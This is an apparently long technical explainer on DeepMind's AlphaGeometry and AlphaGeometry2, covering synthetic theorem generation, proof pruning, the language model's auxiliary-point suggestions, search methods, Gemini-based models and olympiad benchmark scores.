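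The computation needed to try every subset grows quickly, since each additional point doubles the number of subsets. Five points have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, and each may need its own run of the engine. AG2 uses much larger diagrams, so Chervonyi and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a greedy one that goes through the points once, which takes twenty checks for twenty points. It removes a point, checks whether the engine can still prove the goal, and puts the point back if it can't.

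To see how this works, start with A, B, C and H and add five points in this order: the feet E and F, the midpoint M of BC, the midpoint N of EM, and the midpoint L of MN. The goal is again AH ⊥ BC. The greedy method starts with the point that was built last:

| Point tried | Extra points left without it | Can the engine still prove the goal? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | E, F, M, N | Yes | Remove L |
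| N | E, F, M | Yes | Remove N |
| M | E, F | Yes | Remove M |
| F | E | Yes | Remove F |
| E | None | No | Keep E |

Five checks leave one auxiliary point, which is the best possible result here.

Checking the points in the opposite order, starting with E, would give a worse result. The program must be able to construct the remaining figure, so it can't remove a point while another point's definition refers to it. It would have to keep E because N is the midpoint of EM. It could remove F. It would have to keep M because the definitions of N and L refer to it, and N because the definition of L refers to it. It could then remove L, but it would already have passed M and N. The final set would be E, M and N, although the proof doesn't need two of these points.

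Chervonyi and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of monotonicity. The greedy method is sure to leave no superfluous point if its check is *monotonic*, meaning that when a set of points passes, every larger set passes too. Provability has this property, since extra points don't take away any facts. It fails once the check also requires that the figure can be constructed. In our example, E alone passes, but E and N together do not, because N needs M. Going through the points in reverse order of construction solves this. (The paper says to begin with the points "that do not depend on any other points", but it must mean those on which no other points depend, since it puts the initial points of the construction last.)

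Even when it tries points in the right order, the greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose a theorem can be proved with one extra point, P, or with two others, Q and R. If the program tries removing P first, it succeeds because Q and R are still enough, and then it has to keep both. An exhaustive search would have found that P alone is enough. Some of AG2's examples will therefore have more auxiliary points than necessary, though none that can be removed without breaking the proof.

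### AG1's hundred million theorems

Trinh and colleagues ran the generator on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and got roughly 500 million theorems with proofs. Many were the same theorem written differently, so the program put each one into a standard form, for example by sorting the points within a statement, and removed the duplicates. That left about 100 million unique theorems, of which about 9 million had at least one auxiliary point.

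Published accounts differ on how many random figures this took. *MIT Technology Review*, quoted in the Lean community discussion, reported nearly half a billion. Google DeepMind's announcement of AG1 gave one billion, and the *Nature* paper gave "nearly 1 billion". The developers' two accounts agree, so the higher number is almost certainly right. The lower one probably comes from confusing the figures with the 500 million proofs obtained from them.

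This yield is surprisingly small. If nearly a billion figures gave 500 million proofs, about half of the figures or more contributed nothing, although even our small recipe leads to several theorems. Duan and colleagues report that TongGeometry, a later system that draws on existing human problems, extracted 6 billion problems from somewhat more than 100 million figures. AG1's generator may have discarded many trivial or repeated facts before they were counted, but the AG1 paper doesn't explain the difference.

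Most of AG1's synthetic proofs are short. Trinh and colleagues report that only about 0.05% of them are longer than AG1's average proof on the test problems. That is about 50,000 out of 100 million, so the model learned mainly from problems much easier than those it would later face. Still, they write that many of the synthetic proofs have more than 200 steps, about four times the average for olympiad theorems. The longest has 247 steps and two auxiliary constructions.

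The generator produced some well-known theorems by chance. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the composite actions on its list, such as taking a centroid or an excentre, which produce the premises of classical theorems fairly often. In the generated data, they found nearly 20 of the problems collected in JGEX, which are mostly well known or of moderate difficulty, but none of the 30 IMO problems in the test set.

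The second comparison matters more because a random generator could produce a test problem by chance. The check would catch a copy with its letters or statements reordered, but it could miss the same problem constructed differently, as in the two constructions of H above. Still, the generator had no information about the test problems, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that the space of harder theorems is much larger than the part they sampled.

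The synthetic data is also limited to theorems the engine can derive from the points in the random figure. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that AG1 uses much more elementary tools than people do, and that this narrows what the data covers. A theorem that a person would prove in a few lines with an advanced method enters the data only if the random figure happens to contain all the points needed for an elementary proof.

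### What AG2 changed

AG2 uses the same procedure on a larger scale. Its engine is hundreds of times faster and its pruning takes less computation, so Chervonyi and colleagues could work with larger figures and be more selective about what they kept.

| | AG1 | AG2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems in the training data | About 100 million | About 300 million |
| Share with auxiliary points | 9% | 50% |
| Size of the random figures | | Twice AG1's |
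| Points and premises in a theorem | | Up to twice as many |
| Steps in a proof | | Up to ten times as many |
| Pruning | Exhaustive | Greedy |
| Theorems about moving points | No | Yes |

The largest of these changes is in the share of theorems with auxiliary points. About 150 million of AG2's 300 million theorems have them, nearly 17 times AG1's 9 million. Chervonyi and colleagues may mean this increase when they call the new dataset an order of magnitude larger, since the total number of theorems only tripled. They might also mean the amount of text, because the proofs can be much longer.

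Chervonyi and colleagues report that they deliberately rebalanced the data to produce the even split, so it does not mean that half of all theorems need an extra point. They also balanced the types of conclusion, such as equal angles, parallel lines and points on a circle. Without this balancing, a generator tends to produce far more of some types than of others. If four points lie on a circle, for instance, several pairs of angles are equal, and each equality is a possible theorem.

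### Theorems about moving points

AG2's generator also produces locus theorems, which AG1's could not produce. A locus is the path that a point follows while another point moves. In a typical locus theorem, M stays on a fixed circle while X moves around a different given circle. To find such theorems, the program has to track which points move when X does.

For this purpose it records, for each point A, the set of points that control A's movement, which Chervonyi and colleagues write as P(A). If a point's construction fixes its position, it moves only when the points that control it move. For example, if A is the midpoint of BC and D is the midpoint of AC, then P(D) = {B, C}. If A can instead be anywhere on the line BC, it can also move by itself, so P(A) = {A, B, C}.

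To discover a locus theorem, the program could start with three free points O, A and B, and draw the circle with centre O through B. It could then place a point X anywhere on this circle and add the midpoints M of AX, N of AO and K of AB.

| Point | Construction | P |
|---|---|---|
| X | Anywhere on the circle with centre O through B | {X, O, B} |
| M | Midpoint of AX | {A, X, O, B} |
| N | Midpoint of AO | {A, O} |
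| K | Midpoint of AB | {A, B} |

In triangle AOX, segment NM joins the midpoints of two sides, so it is half as long as OX. In the same way, NK is half as long as OB. Since OX and OB are radii of the same circle, NM = NK.

The program now compares the points that control M with those that control N and K. M depends on A, X, O and B, while N and K together depend only on A, O and B. So when X moves around its circle and the other free points stay where they are, M moves but N and K don't. Because M is always at the distance NK from N, it moves on a fixed circle with centre N, which turns the equality of lengths into a locus theorem.

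This statement doesn't mention N or K, so the program moves them into the proof as auxiliary constructions, along with anything else they depend on that isn't already in the problem. A solver has to find the fixed circle as well as prove that M stays on it.

Chervonyi and colleagues list 17 patterns of this kind, which lead to 11 types of statement. The others include a line that always passes through a fixed point, a segment whose length never changes and a line that keeps the same direction. One derived fact can match several patterns. If A, B, C and D lie on a circle, for example, the program may derive that D moves on a fixed circle through A, B and C, or that the circle through B, C and D changes but always passes through the fixed point A. The result depends on the order in which the program constructed the four points.

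## What does AlphaGeometry's language model do when the engine is stuck?

When AG1's engine runs out of new facts before it reaches the goal, the program uses a language model to propose a new point. The model receives the problem as a string of symbols and continues the string, and the program reads the continuation as a construction.

### The model and its training strings

AG1's model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most modern language models. Trinh and colleagues trained it from scratch on synthetic theorems alone. It has 12 layers and 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting the layers that turn symbols into numbers and back. This makes it about a tenth the size of GPT-2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its vocabulary has 757 entries, while general-purpose models usually have tens of thousands or more.

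Each training string lists the premises, then the conclusion, then the proof, which begins with the auxiliary points if the theorem needs any. The strings abbreviate the domain language, using one symbol for each predicate: `C` for points on a line, `D` for equal lengths, `T` for perpendicular lines and `^` for equal angles. The facts have numbers so that later steps can refer to them.

The language model is trained to predict the next symbol in a text from the symbols before it. It assigns a probability to every symbol in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the symbol that actually comes next. When a theorem's proof needs an extra point, the symbols after the theorem's conclusion describe that point. To predict them well, the model has to learn which constructions tend to go with which premises and conclusions.

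This is why a text predictor can suggest constructions for a new problem. The program gives the model the premises and conclusion, followed by a marker for an auxiliary point, and the model writes until the next semicolon. The model also learned to write the deductions that follow, but Chervonyi and colleagues note that the original AlphaGeometry uses only its auxiliary points.

The test problems have to look like the training data, even in small ways. The synthetic theorems name their points alphabetically, so the program renames the points of each problem before passing it to the model.

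### Two phases of training

Trinh and colleagues first trained the model on all 100 million theorems, then on the 9 million with auxiliary points. They call these phases pretraining and fine-tuning, although both use only synthetic theorems. They also tested each phase alone on IMO-AG-30, their set of 30 olympiad problems:

| Training | Steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both phases | 11 million | 25 |
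| All theorems only | 10 million | 23 |
| Only theorems with auxiliary points | 1 million | 21 |
| No model, engine alone | | 14 |

(Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, once describe the model that solved 21 as the one "without fine-tuning", which is the wrong way round.)

Leaving out the first phase did more harm, even though 91% of its theorems have no auxiliary points. Trinh and colleagues explain this by the connection between constructions and the engine. A new point is useful only if the engine can deduce something from it, and proofs by pure deduction show what the engine can deduce. For example, if the engine had the theorem about the three altitudes as a rule, it wouldn't need an extra point to prove it.

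This is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. The model trained only on theorems with auxiliary points also had less than a tenth as much data and a tenth as many steps as the one trained on all theorems, so it might have done worse for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would have used equally large datasets with and without the pure deduction proofs. The differences are also small. The engine solves 14 problems alone, and the three models add 11, 9 and 7. Trinh and colleagues report only one score for each model.

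### The exchange for the isosceles triangle

In the isosceles example, AB = AC and the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. The strings below are a reconstruction, based on the format of logged runs and leaving out the special markers:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Problem sent to the model | `a : ; b : ; c : D a b a c 00 ? ^ b a b c c b c a` |
| Model's reply | `d : C b c d 01 D b d c d 02 ;` |
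| Translation for the engine | `d = on_line d b c, on_bline d c b` |

The problem string lists the points A, B and C, with the fact AB = AC attached to C and the goal after the question mark. The model's reply adds a point D that lies on line BC and satisfies BD = CD. The program translates these conditions into construction actions, which place D on line BC and on the perpendicular bisector of BC. The engine can now compare triangles ABD and ACD.

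This exchange wouldn't happen in AG1 in practice. AG1 already has the theorem as a rule, and Sicca and colleagues found that its standard construction for an isosceles triangle includes the equal angles.

For the altitude theorem, however, Trinh and colleagues published a log of a real run with their code. The problem is to prove that AH ⊥ BC when BH ⊥ AC and CH ⊥ AB, and the program renames H as D. The engine stops after about 0.02 seconds without a proof, and the program then sends the problem to the model as a string. The two given conditions become `T a b c d 00 T a c b d 01`, and the goal, which follows a question mark, is `T a d b c`.

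The settings in this run allow two suggestions. One places E at distance AB from C and distance AC from B, with a score of −1.186. The other is `e : C a c e 02 C b d e 03 ;`, which places E where AC meets BD, at the foot of the altitude from B, with a score of −1.102. Such scores are normally logarithms of probabilities, which would make these about 31% and 33%. The program tries the higher-scoring suggestion first, and the engine finds a proof in about a tenth of a second, so the program never tries the other.

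### What passes between the model and the engine

In the search code that DeepMind released, the program adds each new construction to the problem statement, makes a new drawing and computes the deduction closure from the beginning. It doesn't reuse the facts from the previous run, so the engine repeats much of its work.

The model doesn't receive those facts either. If the engine fails again, the program adds the last construction to the model's string and has the model generate another point. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, AG1's model receives only the problem statement, a limitation that AG2 removes. The string therefore doesn't show how close the engine came to a proof. Anything the model has learned about the engine's abilities comes from training.

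### Beam search

Trying one suggestion at a time would rarely be enough to solve an olympiad problem, so AG1 follows many sequences of constructions in parallel. It uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions at each step, each consisting of the original figure plus the points added so far.

In the full search, the model makes 32 suggestions for the original figure, and the engine tries each one. If none leads to a proof, the model makes 32 suggestions for each of the new figures, which gives up to 1,024 figures with two extra points. The program keeps the best 512 and continues from those. It stops at the first proof or after 16 rounds. (The number 32 has nothing to do with geometry. It was the most that fitted in the memory of the graphics processor.)

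From the third round on, the engine may have to try 512 × 32 = 16,384 figures per round. A full search could therefore run the engine about 230,000 times for a single problem. Without the limit of 512, the last round alone would have 32¹⁶ figures, or about 10²⁴.

The program ranks the figures only by the model's scores, added up over all the points in a sequence. The ranking doesn't depend on how many new facts the engine deduced after a point was added, so a useful construction can drop out of the search because the model gave it a low probability, even if the engine had almost reached the goal.

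A much smaller search still solves most of the same problems. Trinh and colleagues solved 21 out of 30 when they kept 8 figures per round instead of 512, and also when they kept 512 but stopped after two rounds. Two rounds can add at most two points, so at least 7 of the 11 problems that needed the model can be solved by adding one or two points. The two-round search runs the engine at most 1,056 times, less than half a percent of the number for the full search, so most of the full search's effort went into the last four problems.

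*AG4Masses*, an independent developer's version of AG1 modified for ordinary computers, gives some idea of what the model suggests. One test was to prove that triangle ABE is equilateral, given a square ABCD and a point E inside it with 15° angles at C and D. AG1 solved it on the third attempt. For a version of Napoleon's theorem, the program found the four auxiliary points it needed after trying about 360 figures.

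Ceva's theorem, about three lines through the corners of a triangle that meet at one point, went much worse. The developer had to restate it with an extra point because AG1's language can't express its conclusion, and the program still hadn't found a proof after trying more than 10,000 figures. A typical human proof draws a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side, which requires two extra points. Only about 10% of the model's suggestions involved parallel lines. On this and other problems, the developer found that it tended to suggest midpoints and reflections. This shows how the model's bias toward certain constructions can waste thousands of attempts, though it is one person's experience with a search far smaller than the full 230,000 runs.

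### Why a bad suggestion costs only time

The model can suggest a construction but can't add a step of deduction. Suppose the engine uses D, the midpoint of BC, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Every segment has a midpoint, and the conclusion doesn't mention D, so the conclusion also holds for the original triangle. A useless point would have given the engine a larger figure to work through, but no false facts. AG1 also prunes points that didn't help from its finished proofs, as it does from its training data.

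This argument works only if a suggestion does no more than define a new point. A string could also contain an unproved claim about the figure, so DeepMind's code checks each reply before the engine uses it. For the isosceles triangle, the program would reject these replies:

| Reply | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| `b : C a c b 01 ;` | B already exists |
| `d : C b e d 01 ;` | There is no point E |
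| `d : ^ b a b c c b c a 01 ;` | The condition doesn't mention D |
| `d : C b c d 01 D b d c d 02 T a d b c 03 ;` | There are more than two conditions |

The last two checks matter most for correctness. The reply in the third row asserts the goal. In the fourth row, the first two conditions already make D the midpoint of BC, so the third is a claim that AD is perpendicular to BC. This is true in an isosceles triangle, but the engine would have accepted it without proof.

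The program also tries to place the new point in its drawing and rejects the suggestion if it can't, for instance when a line and a circle don't meet. But a line and a circle may meet in the drawing and not in another figure that fits the same premises. A proof that uses their intersection applies directly only to figures where they meet.

One kind of mistake in this part of the program loses good suggestions and another crashes the program, but neither produces a false proof. In a lightly modified copy of DeepMind's code, one function requires eight points for an equality of angles but the next accepts only six, so the program appears to reject every construction that the model defines by equal angles. *AG4Masses* reports that some invalid replies from the model get past the checks and crash the program.

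### What this assumes about the engine

Mistakes in the engine are more serious because the model can't compensate for them. Sicca and colleagues describe AG1's code as 16,000 lines of "highly entangled" Python. One class, which defines the graph of facts, is almost 3,000 lines long. Besides the written rules, the engine applies inferences built into the code and takes some facts from the drawing. In the released version, once the engine reports that it has reached the goal, the program writes out the proof without passing it to a separate checker.

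The numerical checks can detect a step that is false in the drawing, but not one that is true there and doesn't follow from the premises, as happened with the unrecorded choice of intersection in AG1's proof of Problem 2 of 2009. The goal itself is always true in the drawing, because the program redraws the figure until it is.

Such a mistake is more likely to matter because the search may try hundreds of thousands of figures and stops as soon as the engine reaches the goal in one of them. A single faulty inference in any figure could therefore end the search with an invalid proof. The same engine also produced the training data, so if a fault made certain constructions seem useful, the model could in principle have learned to suggest them.

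## What changed when AlphaGeometry2 moved to Gemini-based models?

AG1's language model was a small network trained from random weights on synthetic theorems alone. For AG2, Google DeepMind replaced it with several models based on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose language models. A model can be based on Gemini in two ways, only one of which brings in human-written mathematics.

A team can build on Gemini in two ways. It can reuse the network design, training software and tested settings, but start from random weights and train on geometry alone. Or it can start from Gemini's trained weights, which were shaped by huge amounts of text that people wrote, and continue training on geometry. The new model then keeps some of what Gemini learned from that text.

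AG2 includes both models trained from scratch and models that had already been trained on mathematics. Google DeepMind's announcement of AG2, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), mentions only a model "based on Gemini and trained from scratch". The full account by Chervonyi and colleagues describes both kinds.

### Three ways of training

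AG2's models are transformers with a sparse mixture-of-experts design. Some layers of such a network contain several alternative blocks, the "experts", and each token (a symbol, a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. This makes a large model cheaper to run than its number of parameters suggests. Chervonyi and colleagues trained the models in three ways:

| Starting weights | Input | Earlier training on mathematics |
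|---|---|---|
| Random | Problem in the domain language | None |
| A Gemini model specialised in mathematics | Problem in English | Yes |
| Random | Problem and a picture of its diagram | None |

All the Gemini-based models were trained on AG2's synthetic theorems. Chervonyi and colleagues dropped AG1's separate second training phase on theorems with auxiliary points, perhaps because half of AG2's synthetic theorems already include such points.

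The AlphaGeometry2 paper includes learning curves for models with 51 million, 176 million and 3.3 billion parameters. AG1's model had 151 million, so the smallest is about a third of its size and the largest about 22 times as big. The curves show the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 90%, and a loss of 0.05 to about 95%.

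Larger models had a lower loss on the training data, on synthetic problems held back from training, and on IMO problems that AlphaGeometry had solved before. But they didn't solve more problems. A 3.3-billion-parameter model did about as well as smaller ones on the IMO problems, and Chervonyi and colleagues report the same for even larger models, whose sizes they don't give.

The AlphaGeometry2 paper describes the loss as only a rough guide to how well a model helps solve problems. The loss covers the whole proof, while the search uses only the auxiliary points. It also compares the model with one particular solution, although a problem may have several. Since most of a long proof consists of deductions, a model can lower its loss substantially by improving at steps that the symbolic engine carries out anyway.

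The models also became useful after little training. One model trained for only 250 steps of 256 examples each, which is 64,000 examples or about 200 million tokens, while the full dataset has about 300 million theorems. Combined with the engine, this model already solved 27 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, the test set made from the IMO geometry problems of 2000–2024. The engine alone solves 16.

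### Custom tokens and custom language

Chervonyi and colleagues couldn't immediately fine-tune an existing Gemini model on AG2's data, because Gemini has its own tokenizer and had been trained on ordinary language instead of geometric predicates. They therefore tested whether AlphaGeometry needed its special tokens and language.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. AG2's custom tokenizers treat every word of the domain language as one token, so `cyclic` is one token and the point name `b` is another. Their vocabularies have a few thousand entries, while the tokenizer of a large language model has about 300,000, many of which are only parts of words. Chervonyi and colleagues trained models of the same design with both kinds of tokenizer and got the same results on the IMO problems, although researchers often suspect that large language model tokenizers hold models back in mathematics.

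They then translated all the training data into English and trained another model of the same size. Again the results didn't change. But the English stays very close to the original. In the isosceles example, the two facts that made D the midpoint of BC were `coll d b c`, which becomes "d b c are collinear", and `cong d b d c`, which becomes "|d b| = |d c|". The letters stay the same, and so do the numbers that later steps use to refer to each fact.

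The test showed that writing the theorems in words instead of predicates did no harm, so the team could go on to fine-tune a Gemini model that already knew some mathematics. It didn't show that a model could start from the wording of an olympiad paper, where "the incircle touches BC at D" combines several conditions, because a model that trains on this English still receives a complete list of exact conditions. To turn olympiad wording into such a list, the team either translated by hand or used a separate Gemini model.

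### Pre-training on mathematics

Chervonyi and colleagues took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters that had already trained on "public math datasets" and fine-tuned it on AG2's theorems. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on the theorems from scratch.

The pre-trained model began with a lower loss than the model trained from scratch, but after about 200 billion tokens of geometry the two had the same loss. On IMO-AG-50, the pre-trained model performed "on par" with the other and with smaller models. Chervonyi and colleagues don't give the individual scores.

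They don't list the mathematical datasets either. These presumably contain mostly human-written mathematics and may include olympiad problems with solutions. If so, the pre-trained model was trained on human demonstrations in the ordinary sense, possibly including solutions to some of the test problems. Starting from random figures rules out such contamination only in the synthetic data. Any contamination would have favoured the pre-trained model, which makes its failure to do better more striking.

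This is good evidence that a model trained on enough synthetic theorems doesn't need human mathematics to reach AG2's level, but weaker evidence that pre-training taught nothing useful. Much smaller models solved about as many problems as the 3.3-billion-parameter ones, so the number solved seems to depend little on model quality at this level. A modest advantage from pre-training could easily go unnoticed on 50 problems, especially when the engine solves 16 of them alone.

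Pre-training tends to help most when there is little data for the task itself, and here there was plenty. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) found that, given large amounts of data for the new task, small pre-trained models did worse than models trained from scratch. Pre-training may have helped more in *Euclid-Omni* (2026), where Li, Bi and colleagues took a model already trained on mathematics and fine-tuned it on only 100,000 synthetic problems. It solved 22 of AG1's 30 test problems. AG1 solved 25 with a thousand times as many theorems, but the two systems also use different engines, so pre-training may not explain how Euclid-Omni managed with less data.

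### What the pre-trained models added

Chervonyi and colleagues kept the pre-trained models because these models generated slightly different auxiliary points, so one model may solve a problem that another cannot. AG2's search also shares results between the models. Combining them increased the number of problems solved.

The paper doesn't report how much the pre-trained models helped, or how many of the solved problems needed one. It also doesn't include a run of the full system with only the models trained from scratch, which would test this directly. This gap matters for the claim about human demonstrations because the full system includes models that had probably learned from such demonstrations.

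Few of the 50 problems seem to have needed a pre-trained model. In the published results, a single search tree solves 38 problems and the full system solves 42. Chervonyi and colleagues describe the single-tree run as using the "AG1 setup", which is also their name for training from scratch in the domain language. If that run used a model trained from scratch, and the full system solves the same 38 problems, at most four problems needed a pre-trained model. Some or all of those four may instead have needed the wider search.

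In its July 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind described a model trained from scratch and reported that AG2 could solve 83% of IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years. The later paper reports 84% with an ensemble that included pre-trained models. The difference of one percentage point is half a problem on a test of this size. The announcement was short and may have left out some of the models, but if its description was complete, AG2 had reached essentially its final score without pre-training on mathematics.

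Other researchers can't settle the question by running AG2 without its pre-trained models. Chervonyi and colleagues planned to release the engine but not the code for training or for the full search, which depends on Google's internal infrastructure. As *GenesisGeo* points out, the trained models aren't public either.

### Adding a picture

Gemini 1.5, on which AG2's models are based, can process images as well as text. Chervonyi and colleagues trained a family of models from scratch that received a picture of the diagram along with the written problem. This seems natural, since students draw a diagram before they try to solve a geometry problem.

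The training looked promising, but on their own these models solved no more IMO problems than the text models. They proposed somewhat different points, and adding these models to the ensemble helped, but the paper doesn't report how many more problems the ensemble solved as a result.

Chervonyi and colleagues suggest several explanations. IMO diagrams are crowded, and the model processes an image as a sequence of separate patches, which may lose some of the spatial relations between them. The picture may also have added little new information, because AG2's text models already receive a list of facts measured from the drawing. This last explanation seems the most convincing, since a written statement that four points lie on a circle is much easier to use than a picture of four dots and some lines.

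A later experiment found a small benefit. *GenesisGeo* describes a system built on a pre-trained model with 2 billion parameters that can process images. The team tested a version trained only on text and a version with further training on both text and diagrams:

| Test set | Text only | Text and diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| 30 IMO problems from AG1's test | 28 | 29 |
| 95 IMO problems | 59 | 63 |
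| 409 school and olympiad problems | 270 | 278 |

The version with diagrams is ahead on all three sets, by at most about four percentage points. It also had extra training, which may explain part of the difference. It had learned to process images before it saw any geometry diagrams from the project, while AG2's diagram models had to learn this from scratch. That could be why diagrams helped here and not in AG2, but nobody has tested the two approaches under the same conditions.

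### The analysis string

AG1's model worked from the problem statement alone. AG2's models also receive what Chervonyi and colleagues call the *analysis string*, which contains three sets of facts about the original problem:

- S₁ is everything that the engine can derive from the premises.
- S₂ is everything that it can derive from the premises if it also assumes the goal.
- S₃ is everything that is true in the drawing.

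Each set contains the one before it. Adding an assumption doesn't remove any facts, so S₁ lies inside S₂. Whatever follows from true premises and a true goal must also be true in the drawing, so S₂ lies inside S₃. To avoid repetition, the string lists S₁, then the facts in S₂ but not S₁, then those in S₃ but not S₂.

We can illustrate this with the altitude problem, where BH ⊥ AC, CH ⊥ AB and the goal is to prove AH ⊥ BC. Suppose the problem also includes O, the centre of the circle through A, B and C, and M, the midpoint of BC.

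| Part of the string | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | OM ⊥ BC | O and M are both equally far from B and C |
| In S₂ but not S₁ | AH ∥ OM | If the goal is true, both lines are perpendicular to BC |
| In S₃ but not S₂ | AH = 2·OM | This holds in every triangle, but the engine probably can't derive it without another point |

Mathematicians often work backwards from what they want to prove, and the middle part of the string lets the model do something similar. If the engine could prove AH ∥ OM without assuming the goal, the goal would follow, because OM is already known to be perpendicular to BC. The model could look for a point that helps prove the lines parallel. Some facts in this part are less useful, because a consequence of the goal isn't always enough to prove it.

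The last part consists of facts that hold in the drawing but have not yet been proved. For example, AH is exactly twice as long as OM, which suggests that adding a midpoint might help, such as the midpoint of AH, which splits it into two segments the same length as OM.

Assuming the goal and including unproved measurements is safe because the model uses them only to choose a point. The engine still has to prove the goal from the actual premises.

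Computing S₁ and S₂ takes extra deduction, but DDAR2 is fast enough that this adds little time. Chervonyi and colleagues don't report how AG2 performs without the analysis string, so its contribution is unknown.

### Drawing more varied suggestions

AG2 also changed how it obtains suggestions from a model. It samples them at random according to the model's probabilities, 32 for each figure, which AG1 did not do. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the samples are. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, with three possible next tokens:

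| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

At a temperature of 0, the program would always choose the most likely token, and all 32 suggestions would be the same. Chervonyi and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 gave too little variety, while temperatures above 1 produced more strings that broke the rules of the domain language. They settled on 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

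### Several searches that share their results

AG1 ran one beam search for each problem. AG2 runs several at once, with different settings and language models, and lets them share the facts they prove. Chervonyi and colleagues call this method Shared Knowledge Ensemble of Search Trees (SKEST). A search tree starts from the original figure and branches with each new construction. Each node is one attempt, in which the model proposes a construction and the engine runs once on the enlarged figure.

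The searches differ in what they ask of the model and in how they spread their effort:

- The classic tree works as in AG1, with one new point per node.
- In the multi-point tree, the model can propose as many points as it likes at each node. This is possible because it trained on whole proofs, which begin with all their auxiliary points. In practice one round of suggestions often isn't enough, and the program has to ask again.
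- In the uniform tree, the program writes the start of the construction itself, for instance a new point followed by `cong`, `coll`, `cyclic` or `perp`, and the model completes it. This gives each type of construction an equal share of the attempts.
- A deep, narrow tree keeps about 64 figures per round and continues for 10 rounds.
- A shallow, wide tree keeps about 512 figures per round but stops after 4.

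The uniform tree counteracts the kind of bias toward midpoints and reflections that *AG4Masses*'s developer noticed in AG1's model. Because the beginning is forced, the search covers constructions that the model would rarely propose by itself.

All the searches stop when the engine proves the goal at any node. If the engine fails at a node, it may still have proved useful facts, which the program stores in a shared database. The program keeps only new facts about the original figure. It leaves out facts about the node's own auxiliary points, since these points don't exist in the other figures, and facts that the engine can find without any extra point.

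One search might add a point P and use it to prove that A, B, C and D lie on a circle. Since this fact doesn't involve P, another search can start from it without adding P to its own figure.

Sharing proved facts between searches can save a lot of work when a proof splits into separate parts. For example, a proof might need four intermediate facts that each take one extra point to prove, with all four points among the model's first 32 suggestions. An ordinary search has to add all four points to the same figure. If the suggestions stayed the same from round to round, there would be 32⁴, or about a million, sequences of four suggestions, and only 24 of them would contain all the right points. With sharing, the engine proves all four facts in the first round, in 32 separate runs, and a later run can combine them. In real proofs, one intermediate fact often depends on another, so the savings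 are usually smaller, but they can still add up.

Sharing and multi-point suggestions may also explain how AG2 finds proofs with many auxiliary points. Its proof of problem G7 from the 2009 shortlist, the list of candidate problems for that year's IMO, adds 13 points, nine of them centres of circles. A tree that adds one point per round would need 13 rounds, and the deep tree in the example above stops after 10. One of the 13 points coincides with a point already in the problem, so the proof also depends on DDAR2's ability to handle two names for the same position.

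### How large should one search be?

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested how the settings affect a single classic search tree. They started with 512 figures per round, 4 rounds and 32 suggestions per figure, and changed one number at a time. The best configuration kept 128 figures per round for 4 rounds, with 32 suggestions per figure. Keeping more figures or generating more suggestions did not solve any more problems.

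The following table gives the largest possible number of engine runs for each search, assuming 32 suggestions per figure and one point at a time:

| Search | Figures kept | Rounds | Engine runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG1, full search | 512 | 16 | 230,432 |
| AG2, deep and narrow | 64 | 10 | 17,440 |
| AG2, shallow and wide | 512 | 4 | 33,824 |
| AG2, best single tree | 128 | 4 | 9,248 |

AG2's best single search tree needs at most 4% as many engine runs as AG1's full search, and each run is much faster. It also solves more problems, but that improvement can't be attributed to the smaller search, because AG2 also has a better engine, more training data and a richer geometry language.

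A larger version of the same search brought no further gains, so the team had good reason to try different searches. The full ensemble solved 42 problems, up from 38, but Chervonyi and colleagues don't separate the effects of the various trees, the different models and the shared facts. They also don't state how many trees and models the full system used.

To keep the hardware busy, AG2 runs its models and engines independently of each other. The models write their suggestions to a database, and free engine processes pick them up. Different search trees can share the same copies of a model. When AG2 works on several problems at once, processes that finish with one problem move on to the others.

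AG2 used no reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves by training on the results of its own attempts. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, learned this way from the proofs it found. AG2's models learned only from the synthetic theorems and, in some cases, from earlier training on mathematics, so solving one problem didn't make them better at the next. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, together with breaking problems into smaller ones, might help AG2 solve the problems it still can't.

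## How many olympiad problems do the systems solve, and what do the scores measure?

AG1 solved 25 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, the test set that its makers put together, and AG2 solved all 30. On IMO-AG-50, which covers the IMO geometry problems of 2000–2024, AG1 solved 27 and AG2 solved 42. Chervonyi and colleagues set these scores beside the average results of IMO medallists on the same problems:

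| | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AG1 | 25 | 27 |
| AG2 | 30 | 42 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 |

(The average for all contestants on IMO-AG-30 is 15.2, according to Sinha and colleagues.)

AG1 is less than one problem behind the average gold medallist on the smaller set, IMO-AG-30, but level with the average bronze medallist on the larger set. This is mostly because IMO-AG-30 contains only problems that AG1's language can express.

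### Which problems are in the test

IMO-AG-30 overstates how much IMO geometry AG1 can do, because it leaves out problems that AG1's language can't express. AG1 solved 25 of its 30 problems (83%), but only 27 of the larger set of 50 (54%). AG1's language covers 33 of those 50, and the other 17 count as failures. Leaving out such problems is reasonable when comparing AG1 with other programs, which is mainly how Trinh and colleagues used IMO-AG-30.

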